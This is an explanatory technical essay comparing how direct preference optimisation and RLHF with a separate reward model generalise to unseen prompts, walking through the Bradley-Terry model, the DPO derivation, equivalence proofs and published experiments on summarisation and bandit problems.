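# How models trained directly on human preference data generalise to unseen prompts, and the effect of dataset size

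## How a language model is trained on a fixed set of human comparisons

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. At that stage it makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, and much of this training uses comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the model learns to write more responses like it. There are two main ways to train on these comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate network, the reward model, to score responses, and then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Direct methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

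DPO is much simpler than RLHF. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that DPO came out in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF at all, and that it set off a long argument about whether anyone still needed reinforcement learning. A good part of that argument concerns generalisation. A preference dataset holds perhaps a hundred thousand prompts, and users will type others. If a directly trained model does as well on those other prompts as one trained by RLHF, there is little reason to use the longer procedure. Whether it does may also depend on the number of comparisons and how long the model is trained on them.

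### The comparisons and who makes them

A preference dataset is a fixed set of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the preferred one. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response politely acknowledges the delay and offers an explanation. The rejected one tells the student to use being busy as an excuse and let the professor deal with it.

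The label doesn't record why the rater preferred one response or, usually, how strongly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) that most datasets have one rater per pair or publish only the majority verdict. A unanimous preference therefore looks the same as a narrow one. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, OpenAI's team hired about 40 contractors. Any two of those who labelled the training data agreed about 73% of the time, so on roughly a quarter of the pairs a different labeller would have given the opposite label.

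Much so-called human preference data no longer comes from humans. For UltraFeedback, a dataset used in many DPO experiments, several language models write four responses to each prompt and GPT-4 scores them. In the usual paired version, the top-scoring response becomes the chosen one and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, 2025). Researchers use AI mostly because it is cheaper. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the labour cost of a human-labelled example at about $1.30, against one or two cents for an example that models both write and label. But in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a language model relabelled 155,577 pairs that people had already voted on and matched the human vote 68% of the time. A policy that generalises well from UltraFeedback has learned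 what GPT-4 scores highly, which only partly overlaps with what people like.

### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from such labels one needs some model of how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

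$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The probability that one response is preferred to another is 50% if their rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. DPO relies on this property.

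Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the rates at which people choose A over B and B over C determine the rate at which they choose A over C. If the first two rates are 60% and 70%, the third must be about 78%, though people's actual rate may differ.

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to give a higher probability to each token of good responses (a token is a word or a piece of one). Researchers call the language model a policy, written $\pi$. It gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. Later training starts from the fine-tuned policy, and a frozen copy of that policy becomes the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

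Next comes the reward model, usually the fine-tuned network with a new final layer that puts out a single number. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response of a pair and $y_l$ for the rejected one. Training minimises the average over the dataset of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

which makes the observed labels as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. With the reward model in hand, the last stage looks for the policy that maximises

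$$\mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

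Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers cannot differentiate this objective directly, so they use reinforcement learning. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each response's reward with a second network's prediction and clips the updates so that the policy changes a little at a time. Instead of using a second network, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the policy generate a group of responses to one prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average.

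### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO rests on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The KL term is itself an average, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, so one can merge it with the reward. After some rearranging, which Lambert goes through line by line, the task turns out to be the minimisation of another KL divergence: the one between the policy and a reweighted reference model, in which every response has its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore the reweighted reference model itself:

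$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the normalising term that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, and there are too many responses to compute it.

The next step runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

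So if one knows the optimal policy, one knows the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels, and with it goes the one quantity nobody could compute. With the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, what remains of the reward is

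$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \big( \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big)$$

This is the implicit reward of a response, and the DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$$

It is the reward model's loss again, with the implicit reward where the reward model's score used to be.

In theory, then, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy. This equivalence assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that training finds the exact optimum among all possible policies. With a finite dataset and a real network, the two methods can produce different policies, and researchers dispute how much these differ on new prompts.

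### One pair in numbers

For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, a reference model might give both responses in a pair a log-probability of −50, about what a 50-token response gets if each token has a probability of 37%. After some training, the model being trained gives the chosen response −48 and the rejected one −55. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. Their difference is 0.7, so the modelled chance that a person prefers the chosen response is σ(0.7), or about 0.67, and the loss is −log 0.67, about 0.40. Before training, both implicit rewards were zero, so the modelled chance was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

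The modelled preference is still only 67%, yet the policy now gives the chosen response $e^7$, or about 1,100, times the probability of the rejected one. The gap between the log-probabilities is this large because $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 1.4 would have given the same 67%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap would have to grow from 7 to 46 to reach 99%. No finite gap brings the loss to zero, so training can keep widening it without limit.

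The loss also depends only on the gap. If the two log-probabilities had gone to −52 and −59, the loss would still be 0.40, even though the chosen response would have become less likely than it was at the start. Each pair's influence on training does shrink, because DPO weights every pair by how badly the implicit reward orders it. In this example the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

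*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tests two methods that are related to DPO and often compared with it. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from individual responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs. Odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO) uses no reference model and combines supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response with a penalty based on the odds of the two responses in a single training stage.

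### What each method trains on

Every step of DPO uses a prompt and two responses from the dataset, and in the method's plain form the policy generates no responses during training. In RLHF, the comparisons train only the reward model. The policy then generates its own responses and the reward model scores them, so the prompts at this stage need no human labels. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations for fine-tuning, 33,000 with rankings for the reward model, and 31,000 with no human labels for PPO.

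Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, sort the field by where the training responses come from. Off-policy training uses responses from elsewhere and can expose a model to behaviour it would rarely produce. On-policy training uses responses generated by the current model, so it corrects mistakes the model actually makes. DPO on a fixed dataset is off-policy, so it depends on the dataset's coverage, meaning how well its responses represent those a good policy would give. Developers can make DPO more on-policy by running it in rounds, with the current policy writing new pairs and a person or a reward model labelling them.

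RLHF and DPO both require extrapolation from the comparison data, but at different stages. In RLHF, the reward model extrapolates throughout reinforcement learning, because it has to score responses unlike any it was trained on. In DPO, the language model extrapolates when someone uses it on new prompts. Training on the dataset's prompts changes weights that the model uses for all prompts, but no term in the loss constrains its responses to prompts outside the dataset.

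### What "unseen" can mean

In the weakest sense, an unseen prompt is a new prompt from the same source as the training data. OpenAI's team split its data by customer, so the test prompts came from people who used the same service but whose prompts were not in the training set. Harder tests change the source of the prompts or the responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) separates these two changes. Under prompt shift, the test prompts come from a different distribution, as when a model trained on summaries of Reddit posts is tested on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Under response shift, the prompts are similar, but a different model wrote the responses to be judged. Lin and colleagues created response shift by having versions of Llama 3 8B answer held-out UltraFeedback prompts. Many experiments train on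 one public dataset and test on another, which mixes the two shifts and makes it unclear which one caused a poor result.

Overfitting means fitting the training comparisons better while doing worse on held-out prompts or responses, and it also happens in reward models. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all these pairs together, the reward model overfit in a single pass because pairs from the same ranking are so closely related. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. Counting only comparisons can therefore mislead about dataset size, since 30,000 comparisons from 30,000 prompts carry more information than 30,000 from 1,000.

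Over-optimisation is a different failure, in which a proxy for quality keeps improving while true quality falls. This can happen even when the proxy does well on held-out pairs, because optimisation favours the responses that the proxy scores too highly. In RLHF the proxy is the reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) concede in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimisation is not clearly defined for such methods. They instead track quality against the KL divergence from the reference model, and look for the point at which further divergence makes the responses worse.

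### How researchers measure generalisation

The easiest measure to compute is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that a model puts in the right order. A reward model orders a pair by its scores. A DPO policy can order it by implicit reward or by plain probability, and the two orders can differ. Suppose the reference model had given the chosen response in the pair above a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, and training had moved these to −58 and −55. The implicit rewards would again be 0.2 and −0.5, which is the right order, but the policy would still give the rejected response the higher probability. Chen and colleagues use the term ranking accuracy only for the order by plain probability, and by that measure open models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO scored below 60% on common preference datasets. Part of the reason may be length, since chosen responses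 tend to be longer and a longer text has a lower probability.

In both versions, a test pair may consist of two responses the policy would almost never write, so accuracy on that pair is weak evidence of what the policy does write. In their 2024 experiments on summarising Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward and the quality of the summaries. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and quality rise together early in training, while the policy is close to the reference model, and move in opposite directions once the policy is far from it. Accuracy on new prompts is therefore evidence of how well the model scores responses, but only indirect evidence of how well it writes them.

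Win rate comes closer to what users care about. The policy writes a response, a judge compares it with a fixed response to the same prompt, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the policy's response wins. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, when only preference data is available, some form of win rate is the only measure that accounts for both what people prefer and how often the policy writes each response. Their proof assumes that a judge is given, and in practice the judge is now nearly always another language model. Karouzos and colleagues used GPT-5-nano and checked it against three human annotators on 60 questions per domain. It agreed with them 62–80% of the time, and they agreed with each other 69–77% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues found similar results with another judge, though from only 50 comparisons per task and with two of the paper's own authors as annotators.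 A model judge therefore agrees with a person about as often as another person does. It may still have a consistent bias, such as towards longer answers, and if the policy was trained on AI labels, those labels may have the same bias.

To measure how well a model generalises to a new domain, Karouzos and colleagues report the generalisation gap, which is the win rate on the training domain minus the win rate on the new one. This gap should be interpreted carefully because domains differ in difficulty and in the quality of the responses the policy has to beat. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B already had a gap of 29 points, beating the reference summary on 45% of Reddit posts and 16% of news articles.

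The third measure replaces people with a model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true quality of each response. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. Because the gold model can score any response at almost no cost, they could track true quality throughout training and see it rise and then fall, which would take an enormous number of human labels. The low cost of labels also makes the method well suited to questions about dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeat the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. But a gold model is a neural network that also learned from preference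 data, so it may share some blind spots with the networks it is used to evaluate. In the basic version of both experiments, it also labels without noise, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, whereas OpenAI's labellers disagreed with one another on about one pair in four.

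## The view that direct training generalises as well as RLHF

People who hold this view think that RLHF takes two stages to reach a policy that DPO can reach in one. If they are right, leaving out the reward model does not make the policy perform worse on familiar or new prompts. They support this with a proof that the two methods have the same solution, an argument about where information about preferences can come from, and a single experiment on prompts from another domain.

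### Why the second stage should add nothing

Rafailov and colleagues prove that a separate reward model can't learn any preferences that DPO's implicit reward can't represent. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This amount cancels in the Bradley-Terry model and doesn't change the optimal policy, so it doesn't matter which of the equivalent rewards a method learns. Each group of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that has DPO's form, and subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any member gives that reward.

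Suppose that β is 1 and a prompt has only two possible responses, each with 50% probability under the reference model. If their rewards are 2 and 1, $\log Z$ is 1.62, and subtracting it from each reward leaves 0.38 and −0.62. These are the implicit rewards of a policy that gives the two responses probabilities of 73% and 27%. Rewards of 102 and 101 lead to the same policy.

The reinforcement learning stage looks redundant too. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that DPO finds, and suppose that a reward model trained on the same comparisons learns exactly the implicit reward of $\hat\pi$. The RLHF objective for a new policy $\pi$ then simplifies, because the reference model cancels:

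$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\beta \log \frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi\big)$$

The right-hand side is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning would therefore use all its computation to reach the policy that DPO had already found. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives a general proof that the two methods have the same set of solutions on a given dataset, even if its coverage is poor, provided that the reward models and the policies can express the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

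On this account, reinforcement learning can only make the result worse, by missing the optimum, and Rafailov and colleagues think this often happens. The normalising term that cancels in DPO doesn't affect PPO's optimum, but leaving it out can make PPO's gradient estimates very noisy. PPO's second network can learn to compensate, though it may be hard to train.

*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* compared DPO with PPO on film reviews. GPT-2 Large continued the opening words of a review, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the result was, which served as the true reward. At every KL divergence from the reference model, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO. It also beat a version of PPO that was trained on the classifier's own scores. Because that version used the true reward, its shortfall must have come from the optimisation.

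### What a reward model cannot add

The information argument starts from the fact that developers compute a reward model from the comparisons. A standard result, the data processing inequality, states that computing one thing from another can't create information:

$$I(\text{preferences};\ \text{reward model}) \le I(\text{preferences};\ \text{comparisons})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Each label is a choice between two responses, so it holds at most one bit, and 100,000 labels hold at most 100,000 bits about what people prefer. A reward model trained on them may then score ten million new responses, but those scores contain no further human judgements. Swamy and colleagues point out that the reward model also gains no advantage from its starting network if it and the DPO policy both begin from the same fine-tuned model.

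The inequality is correct, but it applies only when both methods use the same preference data and the same starting model. The best public reward models have often been trained on a wider range of data than the datasets used for DPO, and in those cases they add information that the DPO policy never had.

It also leaves out how hard the information is to use. Swamy and colleagues compare the situation to a Sudoku whose given squares already determine the solution. Filling in another square adds no information but makes the puzzle easier. They themselves don't accept that direct training works as well in practice. They trained models from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts, using the same loss and number of training steps in each case. DPO on the fixed comparisons gave a 1.4-billion-parameter model a win rate of 50% against human-written summaries. The rate was 56% when the model generated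 new responses and a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them. The main question for those who favour a separate reward model is why a redundant step should help.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

Supporters could cite one experiment in the original DPO paper as direct evidence on new prompts. Rafailov and colleagues started with a version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, that had been fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO, using human comparisons of Reddit summaries, then had both summarise CNN and Daily Mail news articles without further training.

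GPT-4 compared each summary with the one that came with the article and was told to value precision and conciseness. The team used the two sampling temperatures that had worked best on Reddit, 0 and 0.25. At 0 the model always picks its most probable next token, and at 0.25 its choices are slightly random.

| Win rate against the reference summaries | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, temperature 0 | 61% | 57% |
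| News articles, temperature 0 | 36% | 26% |
| News articles, temperature 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

At temperature 0, DPO's lead over PPO grew from 4 points on Reddit to 10 points on news, as DPO's win rate fell by 25 points and PPO's by 31. PPO had trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts, which DPO can't use in its plain form. In theory these should have given PPO an advantage on unfamiliar text, though probably a small one. When Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts on which their models generated responses, the win rate on Reddit posts rose by only about half a point.

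Rafailov and colleagues called their result "initial evidence that DPO policies can generalize similarly well to PPO policies" and wrote that "more comprehensive study is needed". They also asked whether a DPO policy could use unlabelled prompts by labelling its own responses. Others have cited the result less cautiously. Lin and colleagues, whose own experiments favour explicit reward models, describe DPO as having matched or beaten RLHF even on data outside the training distribution, and cite only Rafailov and colleagues for that claim.

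The experiment covers one model size and one change of domain, in which the task stays the same and only the kind of text changes. A model that summarises news well after training on Reddit may still do badly on coding questions or medical advice. The team also gave no news result for GPT-J before preference training, so the comparison lacks a baseline. Both trained models lost to the reference summaries most of the time, and neither may have been any better on news than the model they started from. If so, the 10-point gap would show only that DPO did less damage than PPO, not that it carried preferences to a new domain.

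Using GPT-4 as the judge is a further problem. Rafailov and colleagues checked it against people on Reddit summaries, where it agreed with them 67% of the time and they agreed with one another 65% of the time. But the wording of GPT-4's instructions could change which method won. When DPO and PPO were compared directly on Reddit posts, people preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time when the instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they didn't. The team had good reason to use the version that mentioned conciseness, since its result was closer to people's preferences, but nobody repeated the human check on news articles.

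PPO may also have been a weak baseline. In the film-review test it fell short of the optimum even with a perfect reward, so it could well have fallen short on summaries too. For a separate test on dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a public model that others had trained with PPO, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat an untuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They then replaced PPO in that test with a stand-in that generated 128 responses and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

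*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also examines better reward models and the choice of prompts for the reinforcement learning stage as possible influences on PPO's results. The 2023 comparison tested one PPO setup, and a stronger one might have closed the gap. In 2026, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer models and more methods.

### What the equivalence assumes

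The view depends heavily on the proof because there is so little experimental evidence. Rafailov and colleagues assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that optimisation is exact over all possible policies, and that the reference model gives every response some probability. Even then, the policy matches people's true preferences only if there are unlimited comparisons covering all the responses that matter.

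The proof by Swamy and colleagues doesn't require unlimited data, but it does require that the reward models and the policies can express exactly the same rewards, and that the policies include the optimal one. Other theorems cover reward models or policies that are too limited to meet these conditions.

None of these assumptions connects the training prompts to prompts of another kind. Unlimited comparisons of Reddit summaries would determine how good each summary of a post is relative to the others, and DPO and RLHF would agree on all of them. The loss in this case depends only on behaviour on Reddit posts, so two policies that behave identically there can both be optimal and still summarise every news article differently. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same *set* of optimal policies, but the two methods can reach different members of that set and then write quite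 different summaries of the same article. Which policy a training run reaches depends on the network, its starting weights and the optimiser, none of which the theorem covers.

With a finite dataset, the same freedom extends to Reddit posts that weren't in it. The optimum is also a problem when each pair has only one label, because the chosen response then wins 100% of the observed comparisons and no finite gap minimises DPO's loss. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the exact solution then doesn't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. The RLHF objective penalises leaving the reference model, so we wouldn't expect an equivalent method to have this solution.

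In practice developers stop training early or use weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small. Hu and colleagues note that such measures obscure the link with RLHF, because the derivation of that link assumes optimisation without constraints. So nobody has proved the equivalence for the policies that developers actually train. Lin and colleagues accept that DPO's implicit reward can approximate a separate reward model in the limit, but they found that it ranked responses less accurately after a change of prompts.

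### Who still defends direct training

Recent defences of direct training rely more on its practical advantages than on the proof. The most common is that DPO takes less time and compute, because it doesn't generate responses during training. This saves even more for agents that carry out long research tasks, where each response is a whole sequence of actions. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes such an agent, trained without reinforcement learning. Its developers had a fine-tuned model attempt each task several times and used another language model to score the attempts. They then paired the two best attempts with the two worst and trained with DPO on about 21,000 of the resulting pairs. Saving time and compute is a good reason to choose DPO even if it generalises somewhat worse than RLHF, so it doesn't show that the two methods generalise equally well.

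Stability is another common reason for this view. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) credits DPO with more stable training and adds that PPO has performed worse in experiments, but it cites the 2023 DPO paper for the latter claim, so it isn't independent support. *D2PO* (2024) separately compares the two methods on four tasks with a known true reward and 50,000 initial comparisons. DPO was generally more stable, but it outscored PPO with a fixed reward model on only two tasks. It scored lower on the other two, with 12 against PPO's 24.9 on one of them. All four tests used held-out prompts for the same task, so they provide little evidence about new domains.

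An argument more relevant to generalisation is that RLHF is only as good as its reward model. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a reward model overfits or becomes overconfident, the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy, and PPO tends to collapse into repeating tokens that score highly. A reward model is more likely to be wrong in a new domain, but doing without one isn't necessarily safer, because DPO fits its implicit reward to the same comparisons and that reward can also be wrong on new prompts. The argument works best for developers who have only a poor reward model, and gives little reason to avoid a good one.

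Hu and colleagues defend offline training (training on a fixed set of responses) more than they defend DPO itself. They observe that most of the evidence against offline training comes from tests of DPO and a few similar methods, so a better offline method might still catch up. They also note that many critics keep DPO's loss and change only where the responses come from. They expect offline training to remain useful for prototypes and for teams with little computing power, even if it sometimes gives worse results.

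Two papers from 2026 qualify this view further. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) treats DPO as a strong baseline but notes that it is limited to learning from the two responses stored for each prompt. It proposes adding the reference model's own most likely response and, in some cases, penalising it. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), running DPO in rounds, with new responses each time, consistently beat running it on a fixed dataset. The paper proposes an offline method meant to keep some of that advantage.

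Developers still use DPO. Lambert lists four model families from the second half of 2025 that used it: SmolLM 3, Olmo 3, Liquid AI's LFM2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. Only some of them used plain DPO. NVIDIA combined it with a second offline loss and scored the data with a reward model, while Liquid AI followed it with a round of reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks that DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that most large labs have the engineers to do something better.

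## The view that a separate reward model carries preferences further to new prompts

Most people who favour RLHF think a reward model makes better use of the information in the comparisons and the network it started from, though they accept that it contains no other information. On this view, a reward model trained on one set of prompts also gives sensible scores on many others, and reinforcement learning uses those scores to train the policy on prompts that nobody has labelled. Plain DPO has no such stage, so its policy has to extrapolate to prompts outside the preference dataset without this extra training.

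### Where each method loses accuracy

Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, gave an early formal version of this view. The ideal policy would earn the highest true reward, averaged over all the prompts that users type and all the responses that the policy might give. Nobody can compute that average, so every method estimates it from a limited sample. The estimate can go wrong in three ways:

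- Reward error: the learned reward differs from the true one.
- Response error: the method evaluates the policy on too few responses to each prompt.
- Prompt error: the method evaluates the policy on too few prompts.

Every method has reward error, which more comparisons reduce. DPO also has response error because it uses only the two stored responses to each prompt. RLHF can generate more responses, so developers with enough compute can make this error as small as they like. Adding unlabelled prompts also reduces the prompt error. These prompts are cheap, and Li and colleagues point to a public collection of a million from real users.

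They also limit how far each method's policy can fall short of the best one in true reward. Write $\varepsilon_r$, $\varepsilon_a$ and $\varepsilon_p$ for the worst-case sizes of the reward, response and prompt errors. Without a KL penalty, the shortfall is at most

$$2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_p \ \text{ for RLHF}, \qquad 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_p + 2\varepsilon_a \ \text{ for a direct method}$$

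Each error counts twice because it can make the best policy look worse than it is and another policy look better.

These are upper limits, so they don't prove that RLHF does better in any particular case. The proof treats direct training as maximising a learned reward over the two stored responses, with β set to zero. DPO's loss is constant when β is zero, so the limit describes DPO only loosely.

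A more serious restriction for unseen prompts is that the analysis assumes the extra prompts come from the same distribution as users' prompts. The reward model is not used after training, so an RLHF policy has to extrapolate just as a DPO policy does. A reward model can therefore help with a new kind of prompt mainly when developers have examples of it before training ends.

### Experiments with 20 and 50 comparisons

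Li and colleagues tested their analysis on contextual bandits, which are simplified decision problems. An agent sees a situation, picks one action from a short list and receives a reward. Here the situation stands for a prompt and the action for a response. In the simpler problem, a prompt is a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and there are four possible responses, numbered $a = 0$ to 3. The true reward is

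$$r(s,a) = (a+1)\cos(\pi s) + \frac{2\sin(\pi s)}{a+1}$$

Response 3 is best for prompts below about 0.35, and response 0 is best for higher ones. The reward model receives the cosine and sine terms as features, so it only has to learn their weights. It learned from 20 comparisons between randomly chosen responses. One version of RLHF trained the policy on the prompts from those comparisons, and another used 200 unlabelled prompts.

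In one test, the policy used the reward model's features with sine and cosine swapped. DPO's policy was close to optimal in the ranges of $s$ where the dataset contained prompts. In the other ranges, the policies trained with the reward model tended to do better, and the version with 200 unlabelled prompts did best overall. Supporters of RLHF expect the same pattern in language models.

In another test the policy and the reward model shared the same features, and data from outside the preference dataset still helped. Li and colleagues treat this as a main result because it suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on the reward model having better features. But it is hard to reconcile with the equivalence theorem in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. With shared features, the policy can express the same rewards as the reward model, so DPO and RLHF should have the same optimum and extra prompts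 shouldn't change it. Most likely the policies never reached that optimum. The team found the best reward model with an exact solver but trained the policies by gradient ascent. If so, the test shows that a reward model can make optimisation easier, perhaps for language models too, but it isn't evidence that the reward model generalises better.

The harder problem used small neural networks. Each prompt was a list of 50 numbers with ten possible responses, and a fixed network supplied the true reward. With 50 comparisons, both versions of RLHF did much better than DPO. Using twice as many unlabelled prompts as comparisons improved results further, but adding more made little difference.

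Fifty prompts cover almost none of a 50-dimensional space, so it isn't surprising that adding more prompts helps. Preference datasets for language models are far larger. Swamy and colleagues had about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. With that many prompts, the prompt error may already be close to zero, which would explain why they gained so little from adding more. In both experiments, the extra prompts came from the same source as the labelled ones, so neither tests whether unlabelled prompts from a new domain would help.

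Li and colleagues also cite a precedent from imitation learning, in which a program learns from an expert's recorded behaviour. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's action in each recorded situation, much as DPO raises the probability of each chosen response. Methods that infer a reward from the recordings and then train in situations the expert never met usually do better. The parallel is imperfect because those methods act in an environment and observe the results, while a reward model only scores text.

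### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

Li and colleagues expect the reward model to generalise well but don't explain why it should generalise better than a policy. Swamy and colleagues look for a reason in experiments on summarising Reddit posts. In their second stage, online DPO, a policy writes 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. The fuller results, with GPT-4o as the judge, include a larger model and longer training.

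| Win rate against human-written summaries | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes over the comparisons | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass over the comparisons improved the smaller model by 2.5 points. Training it instead for the same number of extra steps on summaries ranked by the reward model improved it by 9.6 points, with no new human labels.

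One possible reason is that reward models benefit more from varied data, and the human dataset contains summaries from many models. Swamy and colleagues tested this on a narrower dataset, in which every summary came from the fine-tuned model and GPT-4o chose the better of each pair. Online DPO still raised the DPO model's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%. Swamy and colleagues also doubt that the KL penalty explains the gap, since both methods used the same one, but they say they can't rule out any of these factors as a contributor.

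Their own explanation is that judging a response is simpler than writing one, and that networks learn simpler things from fewer examples. In their maze example, learning to judge routes only requires seeing some that reach the exit without crossing a wall, each marked as better than anything else, whereas finding the way from any point requires knowing the best direction at every cell.

Writing has the same difficulty, because a policy produces one token at a time and the value of a token depends on everything that could follow it. With β at 1 and no reference model, the best policy chooses each token with a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where

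$$Q(x, y_{\le t}) = \log \sum_{y' \text{ beginning with } y_{\le t}} e^{\,r(x,y')}$$

The sum covers every complete response that begins with the tokens $y_{\le t}$. A reward model only has to learn $r$, the score of a finished response. A policy network has to learn $Q$, because its raw output for each possible next token serves as $Q$. DPO fits those outputs directly to the comparisons, so it has to learn the harder function from the start.

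On this account, RLHF first finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons and then looks for the best policy under it, so it considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labelled pairs equally well but are not optimal for any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would arrive at the same policy as RLHF if one could restrict its search in the same way, provided the policy network can express the optimal policies. The only way they know to impose this restriction is to train a reward model first. If they are right, RLHF's advantage should extend to unseen prompts, because a simple reward that fits the labelled pairs is more likely than a complex one to hold for other prompts.

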